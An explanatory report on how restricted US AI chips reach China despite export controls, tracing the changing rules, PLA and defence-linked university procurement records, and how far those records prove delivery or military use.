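# What is known about the military and surveillance uses of diverted AI hardware

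## Restricted AI chips, diversion and the meaning of end use

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused those licences by default. The chips still reach China through resellers, shell companies and third countries. Diverted hardware means restricted chips or servers that have reached a place or buyer the export rules did not authorise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, states in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the controls are meant to restrict exports that would advance "China's military modernization and surveillance efforts". Showing that diverted hardware serves the armed forces or the police is harder than showing that it crossed a border, partly because of the hardware itself.

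### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that does most of the arithmetic involved in training or running AI models. Engineers also call it an accelerator, or a GPU (graphics processing unit), a name that comes from earlier chips designed to draw images for video games. A modern AI model consists largely of multiplications and additions on big arrays of numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly and repeats this many times. Running a finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic, but the internal numbers stay fixed. A GPU suits both jobs because it has thousands of small arithmetic units working at once and memory fast enough to supply them with data.

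Buyers usually get AI chips in servers, which combine several of them with ordinary processors, storage and fast internal links. A data centre connects many servers through network switches. Servers commonly hold eight AI chips, so an order for "eight H100s" often means one machine.

An AI chip does the same kind of arithmetic whatever the data represent. A medical scan enters the machine as an array of brightness values, and a radar signature, the pattern of echoes that an aircraft or ship sends back, enters as an array of signal strengths. For face recognition, a model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and the software checks how close two lists are. The owner can change the data and software in an afternoon without touching the hardware. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the non-profit research group C4ADS, lists Chinese purchases and tenders from July 2025 to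 January 2026 whose stated purposes included a hospital AI platform, remote control of a container terminal and a "smart classroom" with a facial recognition server. A general-purpose GPU server could have done the computing for any of them, though the machines were not identical (the hospital lot was servers, storage and networking gear, and the classroom entry gives no chip model).

### The rules from 2022 to the end of 2026

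The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain items destined for a supercomputer in China. Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, then needed a licence. Nvidia responded by introducing the A800 and H800, variants for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. BIS extended the controls to those variants on 17 October 2023. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) reports that BIS also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in newer models in December 2024.

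Nvidia next designed the H20 to fit under the limits. It sold in large numbers until April 2025, when the Commerce Department required a licence for it too. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the US lifted that restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports.

The US loosened its controls further with the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security turned this into a rule in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The ceiling is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, which is a chip's speed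 in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 comes to about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, exceed the ceiling, so the new policy doesn't cover them.

Under the eased policy, an independent laboratory in the US must test the goods, and the Chinese purchaser must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press statement (2026). The easing covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries, and transfers between holders within China, still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). A company that lawfully imports H200s therefore has no easy lawful way to pass them on.

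The number of chips that have arrived in China is less clear than the number Washington approved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip* (2026) puts requests at 3.4 million chips and approvals at more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026 and includes 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Beijing then held back much of the trade. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) described limited deliveries in August under China's own permits, with most of each company's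 allowance to stay outside the mainland. By November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, several internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were still in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then said it had stopped shipping them.

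The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns countries other than China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to serve as diversion routes. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

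It also covers rented computing, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre for a fee. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore generally rent chips lawfully abroad that it could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across linked sites. That equals roughly 760 H100s, and an eight-chip server is about one per cent of it. Data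 centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

### Four legal histories for the same chip

Because the rules changed so often, knowing that a Chinese laboratory owns Nvidia hardware is not enough to determine the hardware's legal history. Press reports often treat four different legal histories as one.

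Smugglers shipped some of the hardware to China without the required licence, usually by declaring a false destination or buyer. This is diversion in the strict sense, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Other hardware entered China lawfully before a ban. Epoch AI counts almost $18 billion worth of H20s imported between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction. An A100 in a Chinese server room may likewise date from 2021. In that case, importing it broke no rule, but reselling it inside China after the ban might have, because US controls also cover transfers within the country.

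Since the US opened H200 sales to China under licence, a growing share of the restricted AI chips there may be licensed. A chip's model name doesn't show how it arrived, because an H200 at Tencent may have been licensed and an identical one at a military institute may have been smuggled. Licensed sales may also involve smugglers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Nvidia's licence applications included requests to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to facilitate its sales. This is an allegation about intermediaries, not a finding that any chips were diverted.

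Finally, a lot of AI work runs on chips that the performance limits never covered, either older and weaker Nvidia cards such as the V100 or processors that Chinese companies designed for the home market. A contract that specifies only "a GPU server" may well refer to one of these.

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and neither is buying them. Beijing separately limits H20 and H200 imports as part of an effort to depend less on US technology. The US does claim jurisdiction over resellers abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes US government guidance that "the law follows the goods", and BIS can fine a foreign firm or the Justice Department can indict its managers. That threat is remote for a small reseller in Shenzhen. Chinese public bodies therefore have little reason to hide a purchase,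 and some name restricted chips in open tenders, which are public notices inviting bids.

### End user and end use

The end user is the organisation that finally holds or operates the hardware. The end use is the work the hardware does, which may differ from what the end user declared. Avellar and Grunewald separate both from a third fact, the end location. A chip may be in the authorised building, in the hands of the authorised company, and still run a prohibited job. If a commercial data centre company rents machines to a police bureau, the company is the end user of the chips, while the end use is police work. A university's procurement office may sign for a server that a defence laboratory on the same campus then books for the year.

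US rules restrict exports according to both the user and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 744.21 Restrictions on certain military end use or military end user* requires a licence to send a listed range of items to China if the exporter has "knowledge" that they are intended, "entirely or in part", for a military end use or a military end user. Military end use covers incorporation into a military item and work that supports such an item's operation, upkeep, development or production. Military end users include the armed services, the national police and any organisation, even a civilian firm, whose work is meant to support military end uses.

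In January 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added stricter controls on military intelligence end uses and end users. Wiley's *Commerce Department Expands Controls on Military Intelligence End Uses and End Users* gives the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as the Chinese example. Other intelligence bodies stayed under the ordinary military rule.

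The Entity List is the BIS list of named organisations that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence, whatever the stated purpose. BIS added Huawei in 2019, and that October it added police bureaus in Xinjiang and several face-recognition companies, so the list serves human-rights aims as well as military ones. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, which does not by itself block chip exports. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all on the Pentagon's list, according to Deccan Chronicle, and BIS approved chips for all four.

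Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert them. When a transaction has warning signs, the exporter must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid finding out. But exporters ask these questions mostly before the sale. Nobody routinely reports afterwards how the servers are being used, so outsiders have to piece it together from records made for other purposes.

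### Five stages of evidence

Those records differ greatly in how much they establish. From least to most, a record may show a request, an awarded contract, a delivery, a running machine or an identified use. In an invented example, an engineering institute in a Chinese province buys eight H100s.

In March the institute publishes a tender for one server with eight H100 chips, for "image processing". The tender is a request, which shows that someone in the institute wanted that model and expected a supplier to be able to find it. The purchase may not happen, because nobody bids or the institute cancels. Burgiss describes a real notice of this kind from January 2025, in which a logistics department of China's Central Military Commission announced its intent to buy an eight-card H100 server.

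An award notice follows in April, listing the winner, a small trading company, and the contract price. An investigator can now look up the company's owners and check whether the price is plausible for genuine H100s. But even a contract with a delivery date doesn't show that the institute received H100s. The company may not have the chips. It may be counting on a smuggler who fails to deliver, or it may persuade the institute to accept a different card.

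An acceptance report signed by an institute employee and listing the serial numbers of a server's eight Nvidia chips is good evidence that the server was delivered. If Nvidia can match the serial numbers to its sales records, it can also identify the first buyer, which helps show whether the chips needed a US licence to reach China. An H100 first sold to a Malaysian data centre in 2024 needed one, whereas an A100 sold to a Chinese company in 2021 entered before the controls began. But the report doesn't show that the institute used the chips, because the server might stay in its crate or move to another organisation within a week.

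A September maintenance invoice for a failed fan, together with usage records from the institute's network, would show that the machine was running, but not what it was used for. A description such as "image processing" could apply equally to crop surveys or missile guidance.

No use was identified until the following year, when a paper by two institute researchers described a model that recognises warships in radar images. They write that it was trained on the institute's eight-H100 server. This use appears to be military, but it is only one project on one machine, and the server may otherwise have been used for crop surveys.

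Evidence does not have to appear in this order. A research paper that names its hardware can show that a machine ran and what it was used for, even if no tender was published, and the delivery can then be inferred. The grade also does not depend on the hardware's legal history. If the institute had trained the same warship model on H20s that it bought in 2024, the military use would be just as well documented, but the hardware might not be diverted. Missing records also need careful interpretation, because a military unit has good reason to publish a tender, which brings in bids, but very little reason to publish what it did with the server.

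## Chinese military tenders that ask for restricted chips

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises some of its purchases openly, and in hundreds of these notices its units ask for advanced American AI chips. The PLA otherwise guards its technical plans, but *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) suggests that it advertises openly to attract bids from commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry.

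Two organisations have collected the notices in bulk. WireScreen, a New York company that sells data on Chinese firms, published a study in June 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published several since September 2025. They counted different things over different years, so their totals can't be added together.

### Which chips, and how often

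WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced the results of a study of over 3,800 purchasing records from China's military and government, covering 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records list an AI chip by model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. John Costello, who wrote the study and used to work in the White House cyber office, also wrote detailed case studies of twenty purchases.

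The figure of 540 is larger than the number of requests for restricted chips. The four models account for at most 322 records, so at least 218 name only other models, some of which may never have needed a licence. WireScreen dates the A800 records to the roughly twelve months when Nvidia could lawfully sell that chip to China. The A100 total may also include requests from before October 2022, when only the rules on military buyers could have blocked a sale. WireScreen says all four models kept appearing after the US restricted them, but its announced totals cover the whole period.

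The buyers include the Air Force, Rocket Force, Aerospace Force, Cyberspace Force and Joint Logistics Support Force, as well as the equipment development arm of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. WireScreen calls this "every major PLA service branch", but its list doesn't include the navy or the ground force. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) uses the more careful phrase "nearly every branch". It names the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare, reconnaissance and domestic surveillance, as the largest buyer among the services, and mentions units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games.

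Two of the buyers were already on the Entity List. The National University of Defense Technology had been listed since 2015, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute, since 2019. The university also awarded the largest contract in the study, paying Digital China, an IT distributor on the Shenzhen stock exchange, 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million) for a computing cluster of 474 nodes, or linked servers. That is about 835,000 yuan a node, including any networking and storage the university bought. WireScreen's announcement doesn't name the cluster's chip model, and it can't be inferred from the average price because clusters often mix servers that have AI chips with servers that don't.

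Costello traced 374 companies connected to these purchases. Some are national firms that have operated for decades, while others have one employee and exist only to bid for a single buyer on the Entity List. Companies repeatedly switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a day. Military buyers also often wanted Nvidia chips inside a server chassis from an approved Chinese brand, such as Sugon or Inspur, which makes the purchase look on paper like one of Chinese equipment.

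### Small purchases on short deadlines

CSET's collection gives a better idea of the PLA's public buying in general. Probasco and colleagues assembled more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set of procurement documents using a list of keywords and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini, which compared each document with a written definition. The model also translated the documents and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the Chinese text.

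The 9,000 requests were chosen using a broad definition that covers hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI, including autonomous vehicles and specialised chips, as well as data collection and labelling. Some requests, particularly those on cyber operations and the sea, never mention AI explicitly but were included because the data might feed an AI system later. The requests are therefore a sample of the PLA's interest in computing and automation, and only a small part of them concerns chips.

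The requests are nonetheless plainly military. Units asked for software to find and track ships, submarines and satellites, a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles, and tools to fabricate video. One wanted to test encryption methods, probably including a standard that the Japanese government used until 2013. Many requests were for facial and gait recognition, mostly to guard bases. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system. Most budgets were relatively small, and deadlines were often three to six months. They interpret this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, but it may equally reflect which projects the PLA is willing to advertise.

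An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The 474-node cluster is an unusually large purchase by comparison, equal to about a tenth of that total.

There are fewer than a third as many awards as requests, but more than a third of the purchases may have succeeded. The request collection includes statements of intent, calls for quotations and full tenders, and a single purchase can produce more than one of these. A unit may also choose a supplier without announcing it. McFaul and colleagues also lack a set of contracts from January to April 2023.

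The 2026 study largely left chip requests for later. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article, McFaul and Bresnick reported "hundreds" of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Most of the attempts to obtain American computing power were direct purchases of chips, some restricted and some not. Many documents in the collection also require Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick say their material doesn't show how much the PLA uses American chips. They promised a fuller study of the PLA's computing requests, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. There is therefore still no independent count by chip model to compare with WireScreen's.

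### What the buyers wanted the chips for

Many buyers name a product without saying what they will use it for. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, a July 2026 investigation of contracts that Nvidia's Chinese partner companies had won from military-linked buyers, found no stated use in most of the records. Some PLA units do describe the intended use. Several examples come from CSET and the Times, and one comes from Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, which relays another outlet's reporting on the PLA's purchasing portal.

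| Stated work | Hardware requested | Buyer and date | How specific it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running hashcat, a password-cracking program | Four servers with A100s | Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing, January 2024 | Names the program, but not whose passwords | The New York Times |
| Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | Sixteen H100s | PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | Names the physics, but not the objects | McFaul and Bresnick |
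| "Intelligent decision-making" support | Four RTX 6000 cards | PLA buyer, no date given | Names a type of system, but not the decisions | Neowin |
| Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | One server with H20s | PLA buyer, July 2025 | Could be almost any engineering project | McFaul and Bresnick |
| AI calculations and training large models | Servers with four H100s | Central Military Commission logistics department, July 2024 | Describes what the chip is for in general | Burgiss |

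Password cracking is the most specific of these uses. Computers normally store a password as a hash, which is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to reverse. Hashcat guesses passwords, calculates the hash of each guess and compares it with the stored one. A GPU can test an enormous number of guesses in parallel. Costello told the Times that the unit most likely wanted to get into password-protected accounts more easily, and that it might also train an AI system to hack. The second suggestion is a guess, since hashcat involves no AI model. Network administrators also use hashcat to find weak passwords among their own staff. The unit required the servers to support hashcat, but they could also be used for other work.

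The stated use of the chips makes little difference under the export rules because the buyer is a military end user, but it matters for assessing what the PLA gains from them.

The request for sixteen H100s probably concerns signatures, meaning how strongly an object reflects radar and how much heat it gives off. Aircraft designers calculate signatures to make a plane harder to detect, and missile designers need them so that a seeker can recognise its target. An interest in signatures strongly suggests weapons research, but the request could fit either attack or defence. The laboratory also named two Chinese language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba. They might write simulation code or search through test reports, but their role in a physics calculation is unclear.

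McFaul and Bresnick can only suggest weapons modelling as one of many possible uses for the H20 server. The chips may have entered China lawfully, since the US did not require a licence to sell the H20 to ordinary Chinese customers until April 2025. Another request, from July 2024, was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour), from a supplier able to provide "V100 or A100" chips. The performance limits never covered the V100, so a supplier could have met that condition without owning any restricted chips.

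Costello sometimes infers how a unit uses chips from the other equipment it bought with them. In 2023 a cyber unit bought A100s and A800s along with network security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen considers this consistent with a test range for offensive cyber operations, where staff could practise attacks on a copy of a target's network. The same equipment would also work for training defenders, so the purchase does not confirm an offensive purpose.

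The military task doesn't always explain the choice of chip. Bresnick (2026) notes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that several military applications, including computer vision, don't necessarily require advanced hardware. A unit may ask for an A100 because the task requires one, or because its engineers already know Nvidia's software.

### A Guangdong contract, stage by stage

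The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a 2022 contract for Sitonholy (Tianjin) Technology to supply high-speed data processing accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong province. Sitonholy won the contract with a bid of 780,000 yuan, about $117,000.

The unit certainly wanted accelerators and looked for a supplier, but it is less certain that it wanted Nvidia's. The Wire China presents the deal as an attempt to sell Nvidia products, and Sitonholy was then an "elite" partner in Nvidia's reseller programme, though the article gives no model number.

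The award is also certain, with a named winner and a price. It may be slightly better evidence of delivery than a promise, because Chinese public buyers must verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. However, Baptista was writing about universities, and the armed forces have their own procurement rules. A supplier that could deliver at the time of the award may also be unable to a few weeks later, especially if new export controls arrive in between.

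The evidence of delivery is only circumstantial. The Wire China found no record of whether Sitonholy fulfilled the contract. In 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring US-origin items to support the PLA's modernisation, which makes a delivery in Guangdong more likely. However, the sanction doesn't identify this contract, and Nvidia says it has had no ongoing business with Sitonholy for several years.

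No public evidence shows the accelerators in operation. The phrase "high-speed data processing" is too vague to establish how they were used, and the idea that a Cyberspace Force unit used them for cyber operations or intelligence is a guess based on the unit's name. It is also unclear whether the chips were exported illegally, because A100s in a 2022 contract may have entered China before that October's export controls.

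So the contract reaches the second of the five stages, with some support for the third. Other cases are weaker, because the supplier sells Nvidia chips but may not have included any in the contract. In 2024 a unit under the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences bought a workstation for 90,000 yuan from Shanghai Pusai Electronics, an Nvidia partner with thirteen employees. The Wire China could not establish that Pusai delivered the machine or that the machine contained anything from Nvidia. Another partner, Shandong Yiran, told the magazine that none of its contracts with a naval aviation university and two unnamed buyers had included Nvidia products.

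### "Acquiring" or "seeking"

WireScreen says the PLA "has been acquiring" Nvidia's chips for years. Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The Times noted in the same article that the records document suppliers agreeing to deliver the chips but "do not document the final delivery". The Wire China likewise wrote that the records don't indicate whether restricted items reached the military.

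The argument that PLA units acquired restricted chips, rather than only requesting them, rests on how buyers and sellers behaved. PLA units sought the same few models year after year. If their suppliers had usually failed to deliver, the units would probably have settled sooner for chips they could get. Companies also changed their names and owners in step with the procurement cycle, which they would probably not have done for contracts that never paid. When a purchase by the Jiangnan Institute fell through, the institute advertised it again, so buyers were apparently keeping track of what was delivered.

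A small trading company may fail to obtain the chips it promised, or may deliver something else. Buyers seem to have been aware of this risk, since some of their requests set conditions that make fraud harder. Burgiss reports that the Central Military Commission's January 2025 notice for an H100 server required "genuine licensed products". Neowin describes other requests that required the H100s to come in their original packaging and the supplier to install them on site.

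Some of the contracts very probably led to deliveries, given how many there are and how many years and buyers they span. But "irrefutably" is too strong a word for any single contract, and the records aren't enough to estimate how many chips the PLA holds. Nvidia's spokesperson disputes the quantity, objecting that the PLA hardly "relies on" what the company calls "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

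Other researchers have been inconsistent about whether the PLA is acquiring American chips or seeking them, and the published records establish only the second without further inference. McFaul and Bresnick wrote in a heading that the PLA "is acquiring" the chips, although each example under it is a request. Two months later Bresnick wrote that the PLA is "seeking to acquire" them and that third-party distributors are likely providing them, with no indication that US companies are. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also used "seeking" in its annual report of November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

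WireScreen has a commercial interest in the stronger version. According to WireScreen's *About Us*, it is a division of The Wire Digital, a news and data company, and has venture capital backing. It markets its platform to multinationals, law firms and governments, and displays the logo of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. If obscure shell companies supply the PLA, exporters and officials have a reason to buy a product that traces them. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but readers can't easily check them because WireScreen provides the full report, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), only on request, according to the report's web page.

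The press coverage adds less confirmation than it seems to, because The Wire China and the Times both worked from WireScreen's analysis. The Wire China also describes WireScreen's operator as its sister company. Both outlets included the caveat about delivery. CSET is a better check because it built its own collection of tenders and found the same pattern of requests. It also has a policy view, with McFaul and Bresnick arguing that inaction on chip restrictions carries far graver risks than the cost to industry.

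### Missing, deleted and repeated notices

The biggest gap is secret purchasing. Neither collection contains classified documents, and McFaul and colleagues write that theirs "almost certainly underestimates" what the Chinese defence sector buys. A unit that wants hardware for a sensitive weapon has the most reason to buy it quietly, so the public notices probably contain too many small experiments and too little of the work that most concerns Washington. Some official data omits the buyer's name, which The Wire China takes as a sign that the buyer is a sensitive state-controlled organisation.

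Published notices also disappear. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. The study doesn't cite them individually, both for that reason and because they are sensitive, so an outsider can't check a translation or look for a later award, although the researchers invite questions about their sources. Deletion distorts trends as well. Someone who starts collecting today will find fewer notices from 2021 than someone who saved them at the time, and may wrongly conclude that demand has grown.

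Repeated notices can make one purchase look like several. A unit that wants one eight-chip server might announce its intention in March, publish a tender in April, get no suitable bid, advertise again in June with a lower specification and name a winner in July. That would produce four records for one machine, and all four might name the A100. The contract for 474 nodes, however, could appear as a single award notice. WireScreen counts records, so 177 mentions of the A100 could stand for fewer than 177 purchases or for thousands of chips.

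Contracts for other work can also include chips. In late 2022, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a telecommunications design institute a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan. The Wire China found that the deliverables included four Nvidia workstations, which a search of notice titles alone would have missed. Searching for "Nvidia" can also overcount purchases of its chips. The Wire China found tenders that allowed either Nvidia chips or others that matched their specifications, and a supplier could fill one of those with Chinese processors.

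### Failed tenders

The same records contain some of the best evidence that the export controls work. Costello told The New York Times that the Jiangnan Institute appeared to have more trouble obtaining chips after the restrictions of 2022 and 2023. Several of its tenders for American AI technology ended without a purchase, and it had to readvertise them in another form. Elsewhere, the PLA lowered its technical requirements and turned to new kinds of suppliers. Costello estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt, and describes the effect of the controls as friction that raised costs and caused delays without cutting off supply.

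A failed tender is good evidence of demand and, in many cases, of a purchase that the controls delayed or prevented, so it is a mistake to count it as a case of the PLA acquiring chips.

Still, tenders can also fail because the budget is too low or only one company bids. To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to compare the failure rate for A100 servers before and after October 2022 with the rate for equipment that stayed unrestricted. According to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026), the commission's annual report attributes China's shortage of computing power "largely" to US export controls. But that judgement covers the whole country, and the PLA could get priority over civilian buyers when chips are scarce.

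Adaptation also makes later records harder to interpret. The Joint Logistics Support Force, for example, has awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU time to Paratera, a commercial computing provider, so it can use chips without buying them. If public requests for H100s decline, the PLA may have switched to Huawei's chips or to rented ones, or it may have stopped publishing its requests.

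## Purchases by universities with defence ties

Chinese universities are the best documented buyers of restricted chips, but their purchases are also the hardest to interpret. They publish award notices even for small purchases, often with the supplier, model and price, whereas many of the PLA's notices are only requests. However, a university that studies missiles also does civilian work, and the notice usually doesn't show which kind of work a server is for.

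This openness comes from how universities spend public money. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *西北工业大学采购管理办法* (2025), the procurement rules of an aerospace university in Xi'an, apply to everything it buys from its budget and anything it leases, so they cover rented computing time as well as hardware. Tsinghua University (2025) announced one of its tenders on both the national government procurement website and its own platform. The notices can describe ordinary purchases in great detail. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Announcement of Bidding Results for the Experimental Computer Procurement Project* (2025) gives the HP desktop model and the street address of the company that sold the university's management school 460,000 yuan worth of teaching computers.

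### Civilian and defence work on one campus

Much of the attention goes to the Seven Sons of National Defense, seven universities with long-standing ties to defence research. All seven are on the Entity List, Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang University since 2001 and the others since 2020. The Wire China reports that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees a department for integrating military and civilian industry, helps to fund the seven and appoint their staff. In 2019, 26% of Northwestern Polytechnical's employed graduates worked for Chinese defence contractors, compared with 24% of Beihang's and 13% of Harbin Institute of Technology's.

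These are strong ties, but the Seven Sons are not military academies like the National University of Defense Technology, which bought the 474-node cluster. A Beihang graduate who now teaches in the US told The Wire China that the university certainly has military contracts but that they make up "a small amount" of its work, and compared it to American universities where Lockheed Martin and Raytheon recruit. Tyler Jost, a specialist in Chinese politics at Brown University, sees a large difference, because the Communist Party controls Chinese universities much more tightly. Neither these views nor the employment figures, which cover where graduates work, are much evidence of how a laboratory uses a particular server.

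US export law treats a whole university as one buyer. Kevin Wolf, an export controls lawyer, told The Wire China that anything made in or shipped from the US needs a licence, "if it's a toothbrush or server", and that the licence will be denied. A restricted chip that reaches a listed university without a licence is therefore diverted hardware, whether a missile laboratory or a language department uses it. Companies in China can lawfully sell listed universities some weaker products made outside the US, provided they don't contain too many controlled parts, so not every Nvidia product at Beihang breaks the rules.

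### Purchases from 2024 to 2026

Reuters reported in April 2024 that ten Chinese entities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. The South China Morning Post's version of the report, *China acquired US-restricted Nvidia AI chips*, lists the Hubei Earthquake Administration, an AI institute in Shandong and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the buyers. Eleven little-known Chinese retailers supplied the chips between November 2023 and February 2024. Reuters couldn't determine whether the retailers were selling stock from before the US tightened its rules in November 2023. Since an earthquake agency was among the buyers, buying these chips is not in itself a sign of military work.

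In a wider search with The New York Times in August 2024, C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Several of the buyers were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large state universities or research laboratories.

Some individual awards from that year are better documented. Burgiss found that in June 2024 Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of AI research, chose Beijing Jinghong Anxin Technology Development to supply H100s, and a month later it chose Nanjing Gezhiwu Technology to supply H800s. The H800 contract required delivery within ten working days. A company that accepts such a deadline probably has the cards or knows someone who does, so the contract is slightly better evidence of delivery than an award with no delivery date.

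In March 2026, Reuters reported that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year (Baptista, 2026). Two of them, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang, were among the Seven Sons. Harbin announced in July 2025 that it had bought a system with eight A100s, and Beihang announced on 16 March 2026 that it had bought a machine-learning workstation with four. Two other universities had sought similar machines, but it was not clear whether they bought them.

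It was also unclear where the servers came from. CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* points out that the A100 was on sale from May 2020, so the servers may have been shipped to China legally. Even if they were, a distributor could still have needed a licence to pass the A100s on to the universities, because both were on the Entity List by June 2020.

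Baptista writes that Harbin Institute of Technology has worked on missile, satellite and robotics technologies. Techzine's *Supermicro servers in the hands of Chinese universities* presents this past work as the purpose of the servers, which the Reuters report does not support. The institute also teaches and does civilian engineering, and the notice could concern any of these activities.

C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. They paid 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million), or roughly 213,000 yuan per chip. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". The seller was a subsidiary of Tsinghua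 Unigroup, a state-linked technology conglomerate, and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

A later report, C4ADS (2026), adds that the chips were bundled inside much larger contracts and that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. It considers the count of 56 chips almost certainly too low, because the count covers only about six months and only chips that the documents name. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The 56 chips would be less than one ten-thousandth of that, so they can't be a representative sample of where diverted hardware goes.

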